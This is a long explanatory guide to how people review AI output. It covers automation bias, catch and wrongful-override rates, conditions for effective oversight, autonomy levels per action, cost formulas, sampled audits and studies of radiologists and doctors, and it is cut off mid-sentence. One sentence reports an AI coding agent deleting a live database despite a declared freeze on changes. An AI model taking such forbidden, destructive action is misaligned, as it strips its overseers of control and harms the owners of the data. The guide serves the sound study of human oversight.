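# How to review AI output well: the skills of an effective human reviewer

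## What a human reviewer of AI output is for, and what rubber-stamping is

A human reviewer of AI output checks what an AI system has produced before it takes effect, and can change it or stop it. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to separate traditions. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in work on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses become further training data. A reviewer prevents harm and authorises actions, whether or not their corrections are also used for training.

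Reviewing AI output is becoming part of jobs that used to consist of doing the work. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians turning from decision-makers into reviewers who accept, reject or revise an AI's diagnosis or drafted message. The agency adds that this arrangement relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

Exam marking is a small but complete example of the job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with grading experience the answers to two exercises, 41 for each, along with the points a language model had awarded. The graders had a printed sample solution and 20 minutes to check the marks, or a little under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They later called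 this inefficient, since they still had to read and assess everything. They suggested instead checking answers with zero or full points and unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worst, or looking for students who would fail because of a harsh mark. Some also suggested checking whichever answers were easiest or most fun. The study is small and qualitative, so it is evidence of how graders approach the job, not of how many wrong marks they catch.

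Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without an examination that could have led to a different decision. Suppose one grader reads forty answers closely and finds nothing to change, while another glances at the top page of the same pile and signs. If the marks happen to be right, the two graders' sheets look the same, but only the first grader's reading could have changed the decision. Approving a mark unread is therefore rubber-stamping even if the mark is correct, and a reviewer who approves 82 marks out of 82 may still have done the job properly.

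Other writers make the same distinction in different terms. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language model applications, separates ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, where the reviewer questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning. The literature it draws on contains repeated warnings that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently enough. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. This term places the fault in the arrangement, often correctly. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment*, an opinion column, imagines a team whose workload grows from 50 decisions a day to 500, at which point review can turn into approval "without anyone consciously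 deciding that it should".

### How a review goes wrong

Much rubber-stamping comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads reviewers to act on wrong outputs (commission errors) and to miss problems because the system did not flag them (omission errors).

Suppose an AI system summarises a supplier's contract for a purchasing manager. The summary gives the notice period as 30 days when it is 90, and the manager makes a commission error by approving it. The summary also leaves out a clause that renews the contract automatically. The manager reads only the summary and never learns of the clause, which is an omission error. Comparing each sentence of the summary with the contract would expose the wrong notice period but could easily miss the renewal clause. To find that clause, the manager has to read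 the contract and look for what the summary leaves out.

The research on these errors developed in aviation, where computers had taken over navigation, fuel planning and much of the fault detection. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in their 1998 study of pilots in computerised cockpits, described automation bias as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, counted both kinds of error among 80 students using a simple flight simulator, some with an automated monitoring aid and some without. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to flag six that needed a response, and it also gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. Even so, those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it, and followed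 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Their overall score was still higher, at 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. In a further experiment, a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Flying a simulator is very different from reviewing a legal draft, but the result is a problem for anyone who judges review by averages, because the aid raised the overall score while making people much worse on the cases where it failed.

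Reviewers can also fail by rejecting too much. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Human-factors researchers have long called these misuse and disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a frequent cause of disuse. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and overriding (changing or rejecting) wrong ones. A reviewer who cannot decide can escalate the output by passing it to someone with more expertise, time or authority.

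### The four results of a review

An output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it. That leaves four possible results.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct decision | Wrongful override (underreliance) |
| **Output is wrong** | Missed error (overreliance) | Correct decision: the error is caught |

If ten of 100 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything makes 90 correct decisions and catches none of the errors. A manager who looks only at the share of correct decisions sees 90 per cent, which is the accuracy the AI system would have had without a reviewer.

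Two rates expose the difference. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides or escalates. The wrongful override rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. Here are three invented reviewers with the same 100 outputs:

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 10) | Right outputs overridden (of 90) | Correct decisions | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
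| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0% | 0% |
| Careful | 7 | 2 | 95 | 70% | about 2% |
| Suspicious | 7 | 18 | 79 | 70% | 20% |

The suspicious reviewer makes fewer correct decisions than the person who never looked, but stops seven errors that person would have let through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A missed bleed on a head scan can kill, while an unnecessary second look takes minutes. But if the reviewer is checking product descriptions for a web shop, the 18 needless rewrites may well cost the shop more than the seven errors would.

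Calculating a reviewer's catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in daily work nobody knows this. One way to estimate the rate is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real outputs and count how many the reviewer finds.

### What practitioners look for in a reviewer

For IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?*, Billy Hurley asked one academic and three company executives what the job takes. Travis Rehl, chief technology officer of the cloud consultancy Innovative Solutions, considers critical thinking central because even the best models get things wrong, so a reviewer should not take an output at face value. His company has a tool that drafts the scope of a customer project from data on earlier projects. Scopes change over time, so a member of the sales team who knows the job must approve each draft. Rehl calls such approval steps "healthy friction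 points". He also considers it a skill to decide, before any output exists, where AI tools belong and where human thinking is preferable.

Shawn Spooner, of the outdoor advertising company Billups, gave an example of domain knowledge. His company's AI tool places mock-ups of billboards in digital copies of real surroundings. He said a Nike advertisement in a setting unrelated to sport would be "wrong by default", and that his staff would recognize the mistake but the AI would not. The image itself may have no visible flaw, so a reviewer who doesn't know the client could approve it in good conscience.

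Aman Mahapatra, of the engineering company Tribeca Softech, compared the reviewer to an air traffic controller, who watches all the planes without building or flying them and makes serious decisions quickly on incomplete information. The skills he listed included sorting cases by risk, which means asking about the "blast radius" if something goes wrong. He also listed knowing what the AI system is optimising for and pressing it with further prompts, such as asking what evidence it has left out. IT Brew also cites an IEEE survey in which 44 per cent of technology leaders ranked ethical practices as a top skill, though the question was about candidates for AI roles in general.

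Aron Lindberg, who teaches information systems at the Stevens Institute of Technology, said reviewers also need to know what data a system processes, how it works with that data and where it is likely to misfire. Without tools for inspecting how a result came about, he said, they cannot form an opinion of it. In his example of semiconductor design, people are involved throughout. They set the requirements, algorithms generate alternatives, and a person then weighs the options for heat and time to market. Other processes are designed to be as automatic as possible, without much thought about what people and machines are each good at, and Lindberg called putting a person at the end of such a process a bit "pro forma".

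These are opinions, and two of the speakers were describing tools they had helped to build or introduce. Later sections compare the opinions with experimental evidence. The speakers' list also emphasizes individual qualities, but a reviewer can have all of them and still be unable to stop anything. Dan Leiva, who advises executives on AI, complains in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that companies announce a human in the loop but withhold the authority to object. He says nobody will object if they are penalized for it.

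### What the person brings and what the organisation supplies

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a more systematic account. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and sets out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce risk reliably.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a tool that recommends university applicants may have enough causal power if they can disregard a recommendation and report the problem. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.

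*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what each would lead to. This knowledge can have gaps, as long as it is enough for the purpose.

*Self-control* means that the person can decide on an action and follow through with it. Boredom or a severe lack of sleep can remove it. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails because of the task, not the watcher's character.

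*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees an admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That overseer may have full power, knowledge and self-control, but lacks fitting intentions.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list on purpose. They describe a competent person as one who is more likely to gain the knowledge, keep the self-control and use the power well, so competence doesn't need to be a separate condition. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, though they caution against treating this as a legal definition. It follows that a reviewer with no real means of stopping an output is not morally responsible for failing to stop it, regardless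 of what is on the sign-off sheet.

The same paper lists sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. Sorted by who can do something about them, they divide roughly like this:

| Condition | What the reviewer brings | What the organisation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Skill in using the available interventions | A working way to change, reject or stop an output, and time to use it |
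| Epistemic access | Domain expertise, conscientious checking | Understandable outputs, a sensible selection of cases to review, enough time |
| Self-control | Self-discipline, alertness to one's own lapses | Work that holds attention and does not exhaust people |
| Fitting intentions | Motivation to find errors | Duties that do not conflict, accountability that does not deter overrides |

A reviewer's causal power depends almost entirely on the organisation. Epistemic access, which covers most of the skills in the IT Brew interviews, depends on both the reviewer and the organisation. An expert with no time or evidence knows too little about the case, and so does a novice with plenty of both. Training can help the individual meet all four conditions, but the organisation usually has to provide it.

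Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions may make them more attentive. But if only an override requires a written report, a reviewer who fears having no good explanation may let the output stand. Reviewers who have seen the AI's answer also tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. One possible remedy is to have them record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

### How much a review can achieve

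*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because the activity is deliberate, somebody must assign the role and train the person for it. The paper's account agrees with that of Sterz and colleagues, but Markus Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both papers, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

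The definition allows for three aims, each more demanding than the one before. In *handover*, the person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If software for detecting brain bleeds breaks down, for example, the radiologist reads the scans unaided and must know enough about the state of the cases to do so safely. In *error detection*, the radiologist must notice that working software has produced an inadequate result and decide whether to override it. This depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the radiologist can see it, and whether the intervention works. *Synergy* requires the person to rely on the AI system appropriately, to the point where the two together do better than either alone.

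The invented reviewers above show how much these aims can differ. The example assumes that overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a right one always introduces an error. The suspicious reviewer detects seven of the ten errors but leaves the organisation with 79 right answers, fewer than the 90 the AI system gave alone. The careful reviewer ends with 95, which is synergy if that person would have got fewer than 95 right without the AI.

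According to Gaube and colleagues, a reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly to detect an error. To act on the error, the reviewer must also be capable of intervening, and intervening must be feasible in the circumstances. Noticing and interpreting are skills, though a poor screen layout can prevent a skilled reviewer from doing either. The organisation has to make the information available and intervention feasible. Capability depends on both the reviewer and the organisation, because it includes expertise and willingness as well as permission.

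*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, challenges the idea of human review. It accepts that people can oversee a narrow tool, because they need only judge whether its result makes sense in a wider context they know. But general-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself. To find an error in it, the reviewer must already know the right answer or work it out independently, so the organisation saves labour only to the extent that it relaxes oversight.

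The graders with their 82 answers had this problem, because the thorough way to check was to grade everything again, which saved them no time. The objection is strongest where checking takes as long as doing the task, but many tasks are quicker to check than to do. For example, comparing a quoted figure with its source is quicker than writing the memo that contains it. In research that *Trusting the Tool* cites, explanations reduced overreliance when verifying the AI's output was easy compared with solving the task alone, which fits this reading. Useful review is therefore possible, but an organisation that counts the hours an AI system saves has to subtract the hours that a real check takes, and for some analytical work little may be left.

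## Deciding where AI belongs and where a person should judge

Whether a real check is worth the time depends on the task. Before the first output arrives, an organisation should therefore decide how much a person will do for each action, rather than for a whole job. "Should AI handle our invoices?" is too broad to answer well, because reading the amount off an invoice carries a very different risk from sending the money.

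### Five questions about each action

Software security offers a usable set of questions. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, looks at AI models that write code, defend it and test it for weaknesses, and proposes five criteria for how far each action may run without a person. The proposal is conceptual. Ghanem reports no new experiment and leaves it to each organisation to say what counts as "high" or "low". The criteria carry over easily to other work:

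1. *Consequence.* How bad would an error be?
2. *Reversibility.* Can somebody undo the action, and how quickly? Ghanem considers this the most important criterion, because undoing an error turns it into a mere cost.
3. *Time-criticality.* Is there enough time for a competent person to review the output before it has to take effect?
4. *Verifiability.* Is there a way to check the output that does not depend on the AI that produced it?
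5. *Adversarial exposure.* Could someone shape the inputs to get the result they want?

A 2025 incident shows why reversibility ranks so high. During a trial of a coding platform, an AI agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. The data was recovered from a stored snapshot.

Verifiability is the hardest of the five to judge, because a second AI model can look like an independent check without being one. Ghanem proposes testing this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first model's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone planted independently. A ratio of 1 means that the two models fail independently. Suppose the first model gets 40 of 1,000 outputs wrong and the checker misses 10 per cent of planted errors. If the models fail independently, four errors should slip through. If the checker misses 30 per cent of the first model's errors, the ratio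 is 3 and twelve slip through. Checking against a purchase order or a kitchen scale avoids this problem, but models with similar training data tend to share blind spots. Ghanem cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

The answers determine the highest level of autonomy that an action may have:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person does the task, perhaps with information from the AI |
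| L1, advisory | The AI proposes; a person decides and acts |
| L2, approved | The AI prepares the action and carries it out once a person has approved that item |
| L3, bounded | The AI acts alone within limits that a person set in advance; a person can stop it and audits a sample |
| L4, full | The AI acts alone; people hear of it afterwards or not at all |

L4 requires low consequences, a quick and automatic way to undo the action, an independent check and little exposure to manipulation. An action that fails only one of these conditions may run at L3. An action that leaves no time for review may also run at L3 if it is reversible or verifiable. For example, a bank has only a second or two to block a suspicious card payment, so nobody can approve each block. But a person can decide beforehand which payments the system may block and how a customer gets the block lifted. L2 is for serious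 or irreversible actions that leave time for an informed review. L1 is for outputs that are hard to verify, if the stakes or exposure to manipulation are high.

These conditions overlap, so a serious action that is also reversible and easy to verify fits both L2 and L3. The cautious choice is then the lower level. Some decisions always stay with people, including changing the requirements, widening the AI's limits, replacing the model and accepting the remaining risk.

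### The questions applied to three ordinary tasks

The tasks below are invented, and another organisation could reasonably answer some of the questions differently.

| | Routing a hotel's guest e-mails | Paying suppliers' invoices | Awarding grants from a university hardship fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Usually low | Moderate to high | High for the student |
| Reversibility | High: staff forward the message | Low once the money has gone | Low if the student has already dropped out |
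| Time to review | Minutes to hours | Days or weeks | Days |
| Independent check | The department that receives the message | Purchase order and delivery note | None for the degree of hardship |
| Manipulation | Little to gain | Fake invoices | Letters written to please the AI |
| Highest level | L3 | L2 | L1 |

The hotel's e-mails would qualify for L4 if every message were harmless, but a few are not, such as a guest's warning about a nut allergy. The hotel can send anything that mentions health or an accident straight to the duty manager, let the AI route the rest, and have someone look through a sample each week.

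In the invoice task, the AI can read and match the documents without anyone's approval, because a mistake at that stage doesn't move any money. A person approves the payment. The company's purchase orders are an unusually good independent check, and it has good reason to use them because fraudsters can write the invoices the AI reads.

For the hardship fund, the AI can collect income and rent figures and list missing documents. It can also suggest an award, but a person has to weigh that suggestion with other information and make the decision, because no document shows how badly a student needs the money.

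### Reasons for a person that a test score does not settle

Suppose the university tested its AI on 500 old applications and found that the AI agreed with the committee more often than individual members did. That would be a strong argument for using it, but at least three questions would remain.

The first consideration is context that never reached the data. A tutor may know that a student's father lost his job the day after the application went in. The misplaced Nike billboard in the IT Brew interviews was a similar case. Missing context does affect accuracy, but in a way that a test on the recorded data can't measure. This consideration matters less if the organisation can give the AI the missing facts, so when someone argues that a person knows the context, the organisation should ask which context they mean and whether a better form would capture it.

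People should also make the choices between values, such as whether the fund should favour the poorest applicants or those whom a small grant would keep at university. The committee can't get the answer from old decisions, which only show what earlier committees preferred. Ghanem argues that every automatic check compares an output with a stated requirement, and that only the people the system serves are entitled to say what the requirement should be. Gaube and colleagues also count judgements about justice and fairness among the tasks of human oversight. A committee can settle much of this once, in its rules, and return to it when a case arises that the rules don't cover.

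A student who is refused money can ask why, and someone who can defend or change the decision should answer. Public bodies in many countries have a legal duty to give reasons. An official who signs an AI-written explanation without reading it has not really met that duty, even if the refusal was correct.

Ghanem concludes that people must keep authority over the requirements, accountability for the outcome and the power to stop the system, but that they can do so without approving individual actions. That seems right for e-mail routing. It is less convincing for the hardship fund, where a particular person is owed reasons for a particular decision.

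### When a person makes the results worse

The case against human involvement is that it can lower accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments). They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

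Each result is a Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A negative value in the table means the combination did worse than what it was compared with.

| Combination compared with | Set of comparisons | g |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | All | −0.23 |
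| The same | Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same | Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same | People stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same | AI stronger than people | −0.54 |

The AI usually helped the person, but on average the organisation would have scored higher by using only the stronger of the two. Decision tasks asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks asked for open-ended content. Creation tasks had only 34 comparisons, too few to distinguish the gain from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically reliable.

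The most important consideration for a reviewer is whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In one experiment, people used an AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time to detect fake hotel reviews, and other participants used one with the same accuracy to classify photographs of birds. People alone judged 55 per cent of the hotel reviews correctly. With the AI they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI's own score. On the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, but the experiments were not set up to test this.

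In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to what a reviewer does. The results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one workplace. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall loss or gain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that most of the systems were classifiers that predate today's leading language models.

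In a successor study covering generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and summarise 420 peer-reviewed papers with 1,955 comparisons, in a run dated October 2026. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Since peer review takes time, many of the models in these papers must be well behind those now on sale. But the earlier result held for newer technology and an almost completely new set of studies, so it is hard to dismiss as a quirk of early classifiers.

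The loss isn't inevitable. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made stock decisions with recommendations from a language model that had used a conventional optimisation algorithm. They scored 0.534 on average, about 10 per cent higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two alternatives, a person with the algorithm or the language model with the algorithm. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, and other features of the experiments could explain the result, but it fits the advice to divide a job into actions and ask who should do each.

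Average accuracy also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth including people even if they lower average accuracy, provided they prevent a few very serious mistakes. An organisation that relies on this argument should check that its reviewers do prevent such mistakes.

### Why people misjudge where they are needed

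Two experiments suggest that experienced staff often won't notice when a task is beyond the AI's ability. That is a reason to follow the procedure, even though relying on their judgment would be simpler.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 with an introduction to writing prompts. About half developed a new shoe in 18 steps, from first ideas to a press release. Those with AI completed 12.2 per cent more steps and worked 25.1 per cent faster, and human graders rated their answers about a third higher.

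The other half had to advise a chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5 per cent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who had also received the introduction. With about 120 people in each group, chance could explain the gap between the last two figures. The consultants with AI finished sooner, and their recommendations scored higher for coherence.

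The researchers chose the brand task because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result doesn't show how often AI misleads professionals. It does show that able people working in their own field failed to notice that they had moved from a task the AI could do to one it couldn't. The boundary between those tasks is now out of date, because although the paper appeared in a journal in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026), the consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. A current model might well solve the brand exercise, but it will have other weak spots, and reviewers are unlikely to be told where they are.

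People also misjudge themselves. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) asked 449 online workers to label 100 photographs, with ten possible answers for each.

| Who labelled the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People, who could hand any photograph to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI, which handed its uncertain photographs to people | 87.0% |

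The small gain from letting people delegate could be due to chance. People delegated sensibly on fairly easy photographs but more or less at random on hard ones. The AI followed a fixed rule, handing over every photograph for which its confidence was lower than people's average accuracy. The researchers calculated the 87 per cent afterwards, from people's answers to all 100 photographs. A perfect division of the work would have reached 89.9 per cent.

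A second experiment, with 453 people, tested two remedies. Advising people to delegate whenever they were less than certain added 1.9 percentage points, which may again be chance. Delegating automatically, based on the certainty they reported, added 2.7. The result was poor because people did not know which photographs they were getting wrong, not because they distrusted AI, since they had followed the advice willingly. Their sense of certainty had some value, as they were right 87 per cent of the time when fully certain and 43 per cent when least certain, but it was too rough to divide the work well.

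This AI was an image classifier from the 2010s, and labelling poodles is very different from reviewing contracts, but a modest practical lesson plausibly still applies. A written rule should determine which cases go to a person, because a reviewer who picks them by feel, as some of the exam graders wanted to, may leave out the cases that need attention. If the rule uses the AI's confidence scores, someone has to check that they are accurate. In this case they were, since they implied 76.9 correct answers and the classifier gave 77.

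### What it is worth to review one output

Once an organisation has rough figures for a task, it can estimate whether reviewing an output pays. The average value of reviewing one output is

**p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c**

where

- *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong,
- *s* is the reviewer's catch rate,
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches,
- *f* is the wrongful override rate,
- *M* is the cost of overriding a right output,
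- *c* is the cost of the review itself.

The first part is the loss the reviewer prevents. The second is the damage the reviewer does by changing correct outputs, and the third is mostly the reviewer's time.

Suppose 4 per cent of an AI's outputs are wrong, and each error that gets through costs $500. Reviewing an output costs $6, and the reviewer wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the correct outputs, at a cost of $100 each. Among 1,000 outputs, 40 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors stops 24 and saves $12,000. Subtracting $1,920 for about 19 wrong overrides and $6,000 for reviewing leaves a net gain of $4,080, or $4.08 per output. A reviewer who catches only 15 per cent stops six errors and saves $3,000, which leaves the organisation $4.92 per output worse off than with no reviewer. The reviewer breaks even at a catch rate of just under 40 per cent.

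The formula also shows when a very accurate AI still needs a reviewer. If one output in 1,000 is wrong but each error costs $100,000, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors is worth about $52 per output, with the other figures unchanged. That value depends on the catch rate for these rare, costly mistakes, which may be much lower than the rate for everyday ones.

The formula leaves out the cost of correcting the errors that reviewers catch. It also puts a monetary value on harm to people, which for a wrongly refused grant is partly a value judgment. And it does not count the value of giving the person affected the reasons they are owed. An organisation may decide to review at a loss because of that duty, but it should then know the size of the loss and not claim to be saving money.

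### Approving every item or auditing a sample

In item-by-item approval, no output takes effect until a person approves it. In a sampled audit, outputs take effect at once and a person later examines some of them, usually chosen at random. Ghanem predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample of well-bounded actions will achieve a higher effective catch rate than approving every one, because people who approve item after item stop checking properly. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis that would be refuted if approvers kept up their catch rate as the volume rose.

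Suppose a reviewer has about $1,000 to review the 1,000 outputs above. They could glance at all of them for $1 each and catch 15 per cent of the errors, or examine 100 of them properly for $6 each and catch 60 per cent of the errors in those 100. If the wrongful override rate is still 2 per cent, glancing at all of them gains $80. Examining 100 gains $408, provided that the errors found can still be undone, and leaves $400 of the budget unspent.

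The audit is the better use of money, but it catches fewer errors. The auditor finds two or three of the about four errors in the sample, while the approvers find six at a glance. Auditing a 10 per cent sample catches more errors directly only if the approvers' catch rate has fallen below 6 per cent. However, the audit can still lead to more corrections overall if its findings apply beyond the sample. If the auditor finds that the AI has misread the currency on one supplier's invoice, for example, the company can pull and correct every invoice from that supplier.

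An audit can also reveal faults that no single output shows. Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups, which overseers can monitor across many decisions but hardly in a single one. The hardship fund might refuse mature students twice as often as younger ones with the same income, even though each refusal looks defensible.

Audits come too late to stop irreversible actions, and they are poor at finding rare faults. If one output in 1,000 contains a disastrous error, a random sample of 100 has only about a one in ten chance of including it, so a clean sample is weak evidence that no such error exists. Vaccaro and colleagues audited *AutoAnalysis*, their large AI-run process, by sampling. A model from a different family checked the figures that the AI agents had extracted from 30 papers and found no errors. By a common rule of thumb, a clean sample of *n* items is compatible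 with a true error rate of up to about 3 divided by *n*. Here, that means up to about 10 per cent of papers could contain errors, even if the checker missed nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues say that larger, independent audits are needed.

Requiring approval for every item therefore suits outputs that are irreversible, severe if wrong or attractive to cheats, as long as reviewers have time to keep their catch rate up. Sampled audit suits large numbers of reversible outputs with small losses. Many tasks need both. The cautious reading of Ghanem's rule puts all supplier payments at L2, but reviewing a recurring $40 bill with a 4 per cent error rate would cost $6 and save only $1.60 on average, even if the reviewer caught every error. The company could require approval for each large payment and each change of bank details, and audit a sample of the small bills.

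### Deciding again when the model changes

All of these decisions rest on measurements of a particular model. Suppose a new version halves the error rate in the example to 2 per cent. Item-by-item approval by a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors now loses the organisation $1.96 per output instead of gaining $4.08. But if the new version has removed the less costly errors and kept the more costly ones, so that the average loss per error rises to $1,500, the same review is worth $10.04 per output, more than before the update. The organisation can't tell which of these has happened from the supplier's announcement that the model is "more accurate".

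A model can also improve until it is stronger than its reviewer, so a person who improved the results last year may now make them worse. The remedy might be to give the reviewer a smaller role, such as checking only for facts that the AI cannot have. For automatic checks, Ghanem recommends remeasuring how independently a model and its checker fail whenever either changes, and keeping the result with the decision it justified.

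The organisation should keep a set of past cases with known answers and run every new version of the AI on them before it goes live. The set should include the kinds of error that would do the most harm. The organisation should also replace cases from time to time and keep them confidential, since anyone who knows the test can prepare for it. Conditions can also change without a new version, as when fraudsters learn what the AI accepts, a supplier redesigns its invoices, or a hotel starts taking bookings from a country whose language the AI handles badly. A rise in the errors found by the regular audit is often the first sign of such a change, which is one reason to keep auditing even tasks that have long run without trouble.

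## Choosing and preparing reviewers

A review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches enough errors. Researchers have found that experienced people and people with AI training still accept many wrong outputs, so choosing a reviewer with long experience or sending one on a course about AI may not be enough.

### What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer needs to know the subject, the particular AI system, and their own tendency to defer to it. People often know only one of the three.

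Some errors are visible only to people who know the subject. In IT Brew's example of a misplaced Nike billboard, even a specialist in image generators could check the mock-up for garbled lettering and impossible shadows and find nothing wrong.

Knowing the system means knowing what data it uses, what it optimises and where it fails. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a commercial algorithm that selected patients for additional care. It measured illness by past spending on each patient. Less money goes to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed the care. In a simulation that replaced spending with a direct measure of illness, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A nurse with decades of experience could easily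 miss this fault when reading a list of the selected patients' names, because it lay in what the designers had chosen to predict.

Reviewers can't easily learn on the job how a system fails. Hundreds of US hospitals used a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily estimate either figure. Somebody therefore has to measure how the system fails and tell the reviewers.

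People tend to defer to human experts as well as to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either a supposed AI system or a supposed human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A candidate who says they are sceptical of computers may therefore still defer when unsure of the answer.

### Whether experience protects reviewers

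In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the other 40 suggestions were wrong.

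| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. They were also less likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two, which may explain why they deferred to it.

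The very experienced group had only five members, the readings had no consequences for patients, and the AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. The study also had no readings without AI. The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent is therefore the difference in accuracy between readings with right suggestions and readings with wrong ones, and we don't know how many of those mammograms the radiologists would have got right by themselves.

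A Swedish study of ear infections includes that comparison. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students, for 30 seconds each. The participants had to choose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection and fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with invented AI probabilities that favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64 to 75 per cent, but on the three misleading photographs it fell in every group:

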